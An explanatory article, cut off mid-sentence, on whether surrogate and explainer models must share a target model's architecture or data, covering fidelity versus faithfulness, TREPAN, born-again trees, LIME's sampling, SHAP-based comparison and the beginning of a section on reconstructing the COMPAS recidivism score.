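# Must a Surrogate Share the Architecture or Training Data of the Model It Explains?

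## What surrogates and explainers are, and what makes them faithful

In machine learning, a surrogate is a model that researchers study in place of another, called the target model, usually because the target is too complicated to read or its owner keeps it secret. For example, a bank might use a neural network with several million weights to decide on loans. An analyst who cannot follow the network's arithmetic can still collect its decisions on a few thousand applications, fit a small decision tree to them and read the tree. She hopes that what she learns about the tree is also true of the network. Whether it is depends on what the two models have in common, and on whether she wants to know what the network decides or why.

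This kind of explanation is post-hoc, meaning that it comes after someone has trained the target without regard to readability. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with intrinsic explanation, where designers restrict a model's architecture so that people can read the model itself. Most post-hoc methods are algorithms, such as measuring how sharply the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method can also be a second model that imitates or describes the target.

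A surrogate imitates the target model, taking the same kind of input and producing the same kind of output, so anyone can run both and compare their outputs directly. An explainer model describes the target, often in ordinary language, and may be unable to do the target's job. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a text generator that developers train on explanations people wrote, and which then supplies a reason for each of the target's decisions. The reasons may sound convincing, but nothing in the training ties them to the target's computation. Explainer models also have to be tested indirectly, because a description contains no decisions to compare with the target's. In forward simulation, one procedure that Jacovi and Goldberg report, people see the input and the explanation but not the target, and try to predict what the target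 decided.

### What the two models can share

A surrogate or an explainer can have several quite different things in common with its target:

- Architecture is the form of the computation: a tree of yes/no questions, say, or a network with a given number of layers. Two models can have the same architecture and not one weight in common.
- The original training data are the examples from which the target learned, together with their labels.
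- The fitting inputs are the inputs on which the analyst runs the target in order to build the second model. They may come from the original training data, from newer records or from a program that makes up artificial cases.
- Weights can match at the start of training (the initialisation) or at the end of it, when a developer makes the second model out of a copy of the finished target. An explainer of the latter sort may have privileged access, an advantage in explaining itself over another model given the same training evidence.
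- Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A second model can take the target's activations as its own input, or its developer can train it to reproduce them.

The phrase "trained on the same data" is ambiguous, because a surrogate can be fitted to the target's training labels or to the target's outputs. A decision tree fitted to a bank's records of which borrowers repaid their loans is a second model of borrowers. To get a model of the bank's loan-approval network, we fit the tree to the network's approval decisions instead. Surrogates are usually fitted to the target's outputs, which is called distillation when both models are neural networks.

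*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measured how much a surrogate's fidelity to a model can differ from its accuracy on the true data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a small neural network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, where R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for and 1 is a perfect score. A linear model fitted to the true costs reached 0.78. Eshbaugh then fitted a second linear model of the same form to the network's predictions. Its R² was 0.92 against those predictions but only 0.67 against the true costs.

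The second linear model's low score is a reason not to read its coefficients as facts about medical costs, but it does not make the model a worse account of the network. The model is a least-squares fit, so no other linear model comes closer to the network's outputs on the inputs used for fitting. Eshbaugh points out that the surrogate left out the part of the network that made it better than a plain linear model. This is one small network on one dataset, so the exact figures should not be given much weight, but it is enough to show that a surrogate can capture 92% of a model's behaviour and still miss the part that made the model worth using.

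### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as one minus an expected loss. Write B for the target (the "black box"), E for the surrogate, p for the distribution from which the inputs x come, and ℓ for a loss function that scores the difference between two outputs. Then

$$\text{fidelity}(E,B) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big].$$

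For yes/no decisions, the simplest loss is 0 when the two outputs match and 1 when they differ. Fidelity is then the probability that the two models agree on an input drawn from p, which can be estimated as the share of matches when both are run on a sample. Numerical outputs have no settled convention. Eshbaugh uses R², while *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) subtracts an average relative error from one. A fidelity of 0.9 in one paper may therefore not be comparable with 0.9 in another.

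The formula does not include the correct answer, so a surrogate gets full credit for reproducing the target's mistakes. It should, since people often want an explanation precisely because the target got something wrong.

Fidelity does depend heavily on the distribution p. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes comparing outputs as a common strategy for surrogates and adds a local version, which measures agreement only near one input. LIME, a widely used method, aims for this local agreement by fitting a separate linear model around each decision. Agreement is easier to achieve in a narrow neighbourhood because a straight line can follow a short stretch of almost any curve. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) makes the same observation about the boundary between a classifier's yes and no. High local fidelity is therefore weak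 evidence that the surrogate matches the model on inputs further away.

Eshbaugh's second real-world test used California housing data. He trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range, where a linear surrogate matched it with an R² of about 0.65. R² fell to 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth but stayed at about 0.65 in the highest. In that highest tenth, the surrogate predicted actual house prices better than the network did, because the network had become unreliable. Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. On one of the datasets in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), a sparse decision tree had a fidelity gap of 8.1% between men and women, more than twice the 3.6% gap in the target model's own performance. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs it was measured on.

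### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. In causal terms, a faithful explanation identifies what produced the output. If it identifies an applicant's income, then changing only that income should be able to change the decision.

They separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A judge who hears why a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend may find the explanation reasonable and still be wrong to rely on it. They would also keep human ratings out of any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

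*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) finds that "fidelity" and "faithfulness" are both used for how well an explanation captures a model's behaviour, and that several competing formulas are used to measure this. Some formulas measure the explanation's approximation error. Others check that it includes every relevant feature, or that it includes no irrelevant ones. Fidelity in the sense above is the first kind of measure, and an explanation can score high on it while completely failing the other two.

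### Right decisions for the wrong reason

Suppose a bank knows whether each applicant has a high income and whether they live in a favoured postcode. The target approves people with a high income and ignores the postcode. The surrogate approves people in the favoured postcode and ignores income. Of 100 applicants, 90 have either both features or neither.

| Applicants | High income | Favoured postcode | Target | Surrogate |
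|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| 45 | no | no | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | yes | no | approve | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | refuse | approve |

Fidelity is 90%, although the two models decide for entirely different reasons. Changing only the income entry on any of the 100 forms always changes the target's decision and never changes the surrogate's. An applicant who asked what to change would be told, based on the surrogate, to move house. That advice wouldn't help any of the refused applicants, including the 45 whose refusal the surrogate predicted correctly.

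In a city where income and postcode agree only half the time, the postcode surrogate's fidelity drops to 50%, though neither model has changed, because fidelity in this example equals the rate at which the two features agree. A different surrogate that uses income, but gets the income wrong for a random tenth of applicants, has a fidelity of 90% in both cities. The two surrogates therefore have the same score in the first city, and if the two features had agreed for all 100 applicants there, the postcode surrogate would have scored 100%.

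Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that if an explanation model is right 90% of the time, nobody knows in advance which 10% of cases it gets wrong. The bank's case is worse, because the surrogate gives the wrong reason for everybody. Rudin's stronger objection is that a model can perform almost identically to the target while using completely different features. She would rather call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani trace the problem to correlation between features, and prove that even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can fail to reveal a feature that users would object to.

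Measures that score explanations directly can help catch the error. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction from the target. Sufficiency is stricter because it also covers inputs that the explanation fits but that were given a different one. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph as savannah, any other photograph with a zebra in it should get that label, even if its own explanation mentions a baobab tree.

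To calculate both for the bank, suppose we explain each of the target's decisions by the applicant's postcode. The target approves 45 of the 50 people in the favoured postcode, so two people drawn at random from that group get the same decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The other postcode gives the same figure. Postcode therefore has a consistency of 0.82, even though the target never uses it. Sufficiency is also 0.82, because each applicant fits exactly one of the two postcode explanations. Income, the true reason, scores 1.0. It scores higher only because there are ten applicants whose income and postcode point to different decisions; without them, postcode would also score 1.0.

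Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure whether inputs that share an explanation share a prediction, which is still a fact about outputs. They show that SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features using a formula from game theory, has perfect consistency. The scores for the features add up to the prediction minus a constant, so two identical sets of scores must belong to identical predictions. They also stress that the results depend on the population. When they divided a standard set of census records into two populations, one with mostly lower earners and one with a larger share of higher earners, a rule-based method called Anchors had the best consistency in the first (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885).

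### Many models fit the same data

As with the bank's two models, many different models can usually fit a finite dataset equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. For example, with 20 yes/no features there are 2²⁰ possible applicants, a little over a million. A hundred records fix the answer for at most a hundred of them, and every way of filling in the rest is a different rule that fits the records perfectly. The choice among these rules is not arbitrary, but it depends on the training method as well as the data.

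This effect applies to surrogates in two ways. A second model trained on the target's original data may learn a different rule that is equally accurate. A surrogate fitted to the target's outputs may also follow a different rule on inputs that were not tried. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that one target can have several high-fidelity explanations that look quite different. When explanations conflict, at most one can be right about the causes, and measuring fidelity does not show which one, if any, is right.

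Two models can therefore agree at three levels, each of which needs its own test. They can agree on outputs (fidelity), on attributions (the scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output), or on mechanism (the internal steps that lead from input to output).

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes "internal fidelity", the similarity between the feature attributions of the surrogate and those of the target. For the bank it would be zero, because the target's decisions are attributed entirely to income and the surrogate's entirely to postcode. Comparing attributions reveals this difference, which counting matching decisions did not, provided that the attribution method tries inputs that break the usual link between income and postcode.

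Two models can agree in their outputs and attributions but use different mechanisms. For example, suppose two programs add three numbers, a, b and c. One computes a + b and then adds c, while the other computes b + c and then adds a. Their outputs agree on every possible input, so any attribution method that uses only inputs and outputs will give the same result for both. But their intermediate sums differ, so an engineer who learned where to find a + b in the first program would not find it in the second.

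The bank's surrogate agrees with the target only on the people who happen to apply, so an analyst can show that the two differ by testing a wider range of inputs. The adding programs agree on every input, so the analyst has to look inside them to tell them apart.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that much work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe this assumption without endorsing it. Researchers usually use it to discredit an explanation method by showing that the method gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. But if the two models reason differently, a faithful method should give different explanations. The counter-example therefore doesn't show that the method is unfaithful unless someone has checked that the models work the same way internally.

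### Matching the target's internal steps

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain neural networks by working out the computations in their layers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) bases its definition of faithfulness on these computations. It calls agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on the intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations there. The explanation has to match the network's "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

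This standard correctly distinguishes the adding programs, but it is very demanding for most surrogates. A decision tree fitted to a network's outputs has no layers and predicts no activations, so there is nothing to compare with the network's activations. A surrogate with a different architecture could qualify only if its builder specified which of its steps corresponds to each layer of the target and then checked that the values matched. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an earlier account of how a network does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) as an explanation they would consider faithful in this sense. They say other mechanistic explanations do less well layer by layer, because substituting them for part of the network noticeably changes its performance.

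Whether a network has just one ur-explanation is less certain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it does, based on an argument from the philosophy of science: scientific theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that networks likewise predict new cases too well for their internal structure to be unrelated to the world. This is a fair reason to think there is structure to find, but it does not prove that only one description fits that structure, and they offer no separate proof. They also accept that what counts as a good explanation depends on how much precision the person asking wants, which is hard to reconcile with a single correct account for every purpose.

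For any network, the full record of its arithmetic on a given input is a perfectly faithful explanation, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention it only to set it aside as unilluminating. Rudin makes a similar point about outputs, arguing that if a surrogate matched its target perfectly, nobody would need the target. That is true for making decisions, since a bank with such a surrogate could switch the network off. But someone who wants to know how the network works would still need the network itself, as the adding programs show.

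An explanation that people can read will leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions, or in one region of the input space but not in another. They leave open how to measure the degree.

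## Decision trees and local linear models fitted to a neural network

A decision tree has no layers or weights to match a neural network's. Researchers choose the different architecture on purpose, because people can understand a small tree or a short weighted sum but not the network. The surrogate can therefore match the network only in the outputs it gives for the same inputs, and how closely they match depends heavily on which inputs the researcher uses to fit the surrogate.

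### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that takes a trained network and its training data and grows a decision tree to imitate the network. It works as follows:

1. The network labels every training example. TREPAN uses these labels, mistakes included, in place of the true ones.
2. The tree starts as a single node, and TREPAN keeps expanding the node where a split could raise fidelity most. It scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so it goes first.
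3. To choose a split, TREPAN examines at least 1,000 inputs. If too few training examples reach the node, it makes up more and has the network label them. It draws each feature's value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path down to the node.
4. A split can test one feature, or it can require at least m of n conditions to hold, such as two out of high income, home ownership and no missed payments.
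5. A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is 95% confident that the network gives the same label to at least 95% of the inputs arriving there. The whole tree stops at 15 splits.

The third step sets TREPAN apart from ordinary tree-growing, which runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets had 303 heart patients, and they held back a tenth of these for testing in each run, so at least 700 of the 1,000 inputs used to choose even the first split were artificial.

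Drawing each feature separately also removes the correlations between features. For the bank whose network used income while a surrogate used postcode, a postcode rule would match the network on only about half of the artificial applicants, so TREPAN would pick income. But some of these inputs describe people who could not exist, such as a retired ten-year-old, and the tree may use up some of its 15 splits on them.

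Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. They compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, which learned from the true labels. The promoter and protein-coding tasks involve recognising particular stretches of DNA, and the voting task uses the voting records of members of the US Congress.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network's errors that TREPAN repeats |
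|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

The last column is calculated from the published results, assuming each task has two possible answers. On the promoter data, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of test cases, and exactly one of them was right in each. Because the network's overall accuracy was 3 percentage points higher, the network alone must have been right on 8.65% of all cases and the tree alone on 5.65%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all cases, so both were wrong on only 3.75%. Someone using the tree to find out why the network had misclassified a promoter would therefore usually find that the tree had classified it correctly, even though the tree's fidelity was 86%.

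Some of the fidelity would have arisen without any copying, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. On the voting data, the accuracies of the network and the C4.5 tree imply that they agreed on at least 81.4% of cases. Craven and Shavlik give no fidelity figures for C4.5, so their experiment doesn't show how much closer TREPAN came to the network by learning from its outputs. Copying the network did produce better trees than learning from the true labels. TREPAN was more accurate than C4.5 on all four tasks, and on protein coding its trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for C4.5.

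TREPAN doesn't require a particular network architecture or training method, and Craven and Shavlik suggest that it would work on other opaque models too. But it uses the network's training data, both as its first examples and to estimate the distributions from which it draws artificial ones.

### When both models are trees

A single decision tree can match its target exactly if the target is a tree ensemble, which is a set of decision trees that vote on each input. Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996 to replace an ensemble with a single "born-again" tree fitted to data generated using the ensemble. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) presents an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every possible input.

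This is possible because every tree in the ensemble splits the inputs by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Together, the thresholds divide the input space into boxes, called cells, and each tree's vote is constant within a cell. Suppose three small trees vote on a loan. The first approves anyone with an income above 20,000, the second anyone with an income above 40,000, and the third anyone with no missed payments. Three income ranges and two kinds of payment record make six cells. A single tree can reproduce the majority vote with two tests per applicant. It first checks for missed payments, then requires an income above 20,000 from applicants with none and above 40,000 from the rest.

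To find the smallest tree in general, Vidal and colleagues work recursively. If Φ(R) is the depth of the shallowest tree that is correct throughout a region R, then Φ(R) is 0 when the ensemble gives one answer everywhere in R, and otherwise

$$\Phi(R)=\min_{\text{splits of }R}\big\{1+\max\big(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\,\Phi(R_{\text{right}})\big)\big\}.$$

The number of cells grows quickly. For example, ten features with nine thresholds each give ten billion cells. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in reasonable time, and that even checking whether a given tree matches the ensemble is NP-hard. They still found optimal trees for many datasets of practical size. But an exact tree may be too big to read. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that such trees can contain many regions that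 do not help classify actual samples.

Surrogates that match a model exactly can still suggest different explanations of it. The three voting trees have a second equivalent, which checks whether income is above 40,000, then whether it is above 20,000, and looks at missed payments only for incomes in between. A reader of the first tree might conclude that payment history comes first, and a reader of the second that income does. Both trees have perfect fidelity on every input, but neither reaches its output by voting, as the ensemble does, so the order of the tests is a property of the surrogate alone.

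A neural network rarely allows an exact match of this kind. If a network approves applicants whose income exceeds their debts, its boundary is a diagonal line. A tree that tests one feature at a time can follow a diagonal only in steps, so it will always classify some applicants differently from the network. Vidal and colleagues say that for networks, faithfulness in their sense is "typically not achievable". It is achievable for ensembles because the two models share the same form. The algorithm doesn't use the training data, since it reads the thresholds off the ensemble's own trees.

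### LIME

A small tree is unlikely to match a large network everywhere, but a simple model may match it near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) on this idea. To explain the target f's output on an input x, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

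G is a family of readable models, and the penalty Ω(g) rises with the complexity of g. The loss 𝓛 measures how badly g imitates f near x:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

If x is an email, LIME creates thousands of variants by deleting random sets of words and runs the target on each. In the formula, z is the shortened email and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words remain. D is the distance between the variant and the original, and the weight π makes closer variants count more. A variant at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance gets 0.02. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates, so g(z′) is the sum of the remaining words' weights. A regression method called Lasso picks at most K words to receive weights, and ordinary least squares then sets those weights.

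For text and images, LIME needs neither the target's training data nor knowledge of its architecture, because it creates variants of the input itself and records the target's output for each one. Changing the input in this way gives better evidence about causes than matching the target's outputs on existing cases.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This pattern makes LIME's explanation easy to believe, though it doesn't prove that the classifier used the word.

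Ribeiro and colleagues also describe what their surrogates cannot express. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of which image patches are present or absent cannot explain why. Linear weights fail when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose "not" and "bad" each make a film review look negative on its own, but "not bad" makes it look positive. A linear surrogate cannot capture this, because two negative weights cannot add up to a positive score.

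Later methods use more flexible surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes a tree-based model because a linear one may miss a curved or hierarchical boundary. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, report that their non-linear surrogate reduced root mean square error by 32% on average compared with existing local methods. These surrogates can match the target's outputs more closely. However, a lower error does not show that a surrogate uses the same features as the target for the same purpose, and a more flexible model has more ways to reach the same outputs.

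### How the fitting inputs change the explanation

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) point out in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that for tables of numbers, such as loan applications, the LIME software instead draws its variants from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset. Only the weights π depend on the input the user wants to explain.

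Laugel and colleagues took 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents separated by a curved boundary, trained a random forest on some of them and ran LIME on the forest. LIME fitted lines with similar slopes at three widely separated points, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each. At one point, the line sloped upwards while the nearest part of the boundary sloped downwards. They then measured fidelity inside circles of different sizes around each point and found that it was lower in the small circles than in the large ones. A surrogate fitted to a small neighbourhood should have the highest fidelity in the small circles, so LIME had mostly captured the overall shape of the boundary.

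Their alternative searches outwards from the input for the nearest point that the target classifies differently, then draws all its samples around that point. Average local fidelity rose on all five datasets, for example from 0.67 to 0.85 on credit data and from 0.64 to 0.79 on news articles. They also tried keeping LIME's samples and narrowing the weights. That was nearly as good on the crescents (0.96 against 0.97) but reached only 0.70 on the credit data. A likely reason is that narrowing the weights adds no samples near the input, and very few of the original ones fall there when the data has many features.

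*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes a similar effect on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, each with its own linear rule based on only a few features. LIME was run on one point per region and could in principle have recovered the local rule every time, but it picked up the three features that divided the regions. When it drew its samples from a narrower range, it also found local structure. However, the known rules describe the data, and the target models may not have learned them exactly, so some of the mismatch between LIME's explanations and the rules could come from the target models.

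A local surrogate can also fail when the input is far from any decision boundary. *bLIMEy* (2019) compares several ways of generating 150 samples around a flower measurement that a random forest had classified. With some of them, no sample reached the nearest boundary, which may leave nothing to fit a local surrogate to. Suppose the bank approves everyone with an income above 40,000, and we want to explain its decision on an applicant who earns 200,000. If every sampled applicant earns between 150,000 and 250,000, the bank approves them all. A surrogate that always predicts "approve" then has perfect fidelity and gives income a weight of zero, even though the bank's decision depends only on income. LIME can avoid this if the target also outputs a probability that changes with income, but not if the target returns only yes or no.

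Unequal numbers of approvals and refusals cause a milder version of the same problem. If the bank approves 140 of 150 sampled applicants, a surrogate that always approves has a fidelity of 93%. One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each class, as listed in the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). The surrogate that always approves would then score 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

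*ABLE* (2025) avoids one-sided samples by generating pairs of points that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary and fitting the surrogate to those pairs. For the applicant earning 200,000, this would reveal the threshold at 40,000. This surrogate answers a different question, because it shows what would have to change for the bank to refuse, while the zero weight correctly shows that small changes in this person's income would make no difference. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, argue that local methods extract different information from the target, so their explanations are generally not comparable. A user who sees two different explanations of one decision therefore needs to know which inputs each method used before concluding that either is wrong.

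The sampled data can also distort a surrogate that does reach the boundary. In an example from *FAT Forensics* (2019), a nearly vertical line would have followed the target's boundary well, but the distribution of the data tilted the linear surrogate. A tree fitted to the same boundary followed it better.

The target becomes less predictable at the edge of the data. Many of the samples around an unusually rich or poor applicant will describe people unlike anyone in the training data, and the target's outputs for them may have little to do with its outputs for ordinary applicants. In Eshbaugh's California housing experiment, the fidelity of a linear surrogate fell by more than half for the lowest incomes. A developer can also deceive users by building a model that looks harmless on artificial inputs but behaves differently on real ones. This is one reason why Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy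 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that explanations can be "misleading, unstable, or manipulable".

### The linearity score

Better sampling can raise fidelity, but it does not show what the surrogate has left out. Eshbaugh's linearity score measures how much of a network's behaviour the best linear surrogate can reproduce. For a network f and its least-squares linear surrogate g,

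$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}.$$

A score of 1 means the network's outputs are a linear function of its inputs. Eshbaugh first tried it on data generated from x·sin(x) plus noise, for x between −4 and 4. The function is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat. The network predicted the data with an R² of 0.98, while its linear surrogate had an R² of about −0.01 against both the data and the network. In this case the low fidelity clearly shows that the surrogate should not be used.

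A high score is harder to interpret. On the medical insurance data, λ was 0.92, but the surrogate did not capture what made the network better than a linear model. It also predicted true costs less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to them.

No linear model can express the non-linear part of the network's behaviour, so the surrogate was bound to miss any advantage that came from it, but this does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. If both are least-squares fits on the same inputs, they can differ only by a linear trend in the network's errors. On those inputs, the trend would have to account for 0.11 of the variance in costs, the difference between the two models' R² scores of 0.78 and 0.67. The network's R² was 0.87, which left only 0.13 of the variance unexplained. Almost all of its error would therefore have been a linear function of the features,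 which training would normally remove. Differences between the samples used for fitting and testing probably account for some of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a high-fidelity surrogate can miss a network's predictive gains, but weaker evidence that copying a network makes a linear model much worse at the original task.

The linearity score also compares only outputs, so it doesn't show whether the surrogate and the network rely on the same features for the 92% of behaviour they share.

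### Comparing attributions with SHAP

To compare the features each model relies on, researchers can calculate attributions for both. A common choice is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players according to what each contributed. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. If F is the set of all features and v(S) is the model's expected output when it knows only the features in S, the attribution for feature i is

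$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes when it adds feature i, and averages that change over every possible order of the features.

In the bank example, the target approves half of all applicants. To compute attributions for an applicant with a high income who lives in the favoured postcode, we fill in any unknown feature at random from the whole population. Learning the income raises the target's expected output from 0.5 to 1, whether or not we already know the postcode. Learning the postcode changes nothing. Income therefore gets an attribution of 0.5 and postcode gets 0. The surrogate uses only postcode, so its attributions are reversed.

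A metric called ShapGAP turns this comparison into a single number. It calculates SHAP attributions for the target f and the surrogate g on each of n inputs and averages the distance between them:

$$\text{ShapGAP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d\big(S_f(x_i),\,S_g(x_i)\big).$$

S(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and d is either the straight-line distance (L2) or the cosine distance, which depends only on the attributions' proportions, not their size. For the bank, the L2 distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, for every applicant, although the two models agree on 90% of decisions.

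This result depends on how SHAP fills in the unknown features. Suppose it uses values from similar applicants, and someone in the favoured postcode has a 90% chance of a high income. Learning the postcode alone now raises the target's expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. For the same applicant, the target's attributions become 0.3 for income and 0.2 for postcode, and the surrogate's become 0.2 and 0.3. The average L2 distance over all 100 applicants falls to about 0.2, so the two models appear to rely on similar features even though they have none in common. A ShapGAP figure therefore needs a description of how the attributions were calculated.

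The paper that proposed ShapGAP tested it on 569 breast-cancer records and 1,000 German credit records, using small decision trees and logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability) fitted to a target's predictions. On both datasets, logistic regression had higher fidelity than the trees but a much larger ShapGAP, so anyone choosing a surrogate by fidelity would have picked the one whose attributions were further from the target's.

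The target in the credit test was a random forest, an ensemble of trees, so the surrogate with the more similar architecture had the more similar attributions, despite its lower fidelity. This suggests that a shared form can help a surrogate rely on the same features, but two small datasets are weak evidence. A difference in units may also explain part of the gap in attributions. A logistic regression's coefficients act on the log-odds, while a random forest outputs a probability. Unless the researchers converted one to the other before calculating SHAP values, the L2 distance would be large even if the two models gave the features the same relative importance. The cosine distance is less affected by this.

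Other metrics compare attributions more roughly, for instance by counting how many of the target's top features are also among the surrogate's. DFKI's catalogue includes tests that compare explanations from several models trained on the same data, to see whether an explanation reflects a general pattern or a quirk of one model. Such tests would be misleading for judging a surrogate, because equally accurate models can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect), and a faithful explanation of the target has to include its quirks.

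ShapGAP cannot detect every difference between two models either. When unknown features are filled in at random from the population, SHAP depends only on a model's outputs, so a born-again tree and the ensemble it replaces would have a ShapGAP of zero. But the single tree contains no votes, so an engineer would still need the ensemble to find out which of its trees were outvoted on a particular loan.

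## Rebuilding the COMPAS recidivism score without its data or inputs

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that courts and jails in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), does not publish the calculation. Researchers who wanted to explain the scores therefore couldn't run COMPAS on inputs of their own choosing, as TREPAN and LIME do with their targets. They had several thousand existing scores and only some of the inputs used to produce them.

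### How COMPAS calculates a score

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, piece together what Northpointe has said about the method. The software takes a questionnaire of 137 items, groups some of them into subscales such as "history of violence", and adds the subscales to two measures of age. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent reoffending:

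$$\begin{aligned}\text{score}=&-w_1(\text{age})-w_2(\text{age at first arrest})+w_3(\text{history of violence})\\&+w_4(\text{vocation and education})+w_5(\text{history of noncompliance}).\end{aligned}$$

The guide does not give the weights. A second score, for reoffending of any kind, uses subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocation and education. The software converts each raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the scores of a local population. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

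Critics have often described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. In 2018, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* put the number at six and explained that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs, not risk. Six makes sense if each subscale counts as one input. Rudin and colleagues list 26 items used in the subscales of each score. From public records, they could calculate 4 of these items for the general score and 11 for the violent one. They had no data on work, education or drug use.

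### ProPublica's regression

Most of those records came from the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated COMPAS in 2016. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but did not share the calculations.

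ProPublica then fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. If P is the probability of a medium or high score rather than a low one, the main terms were

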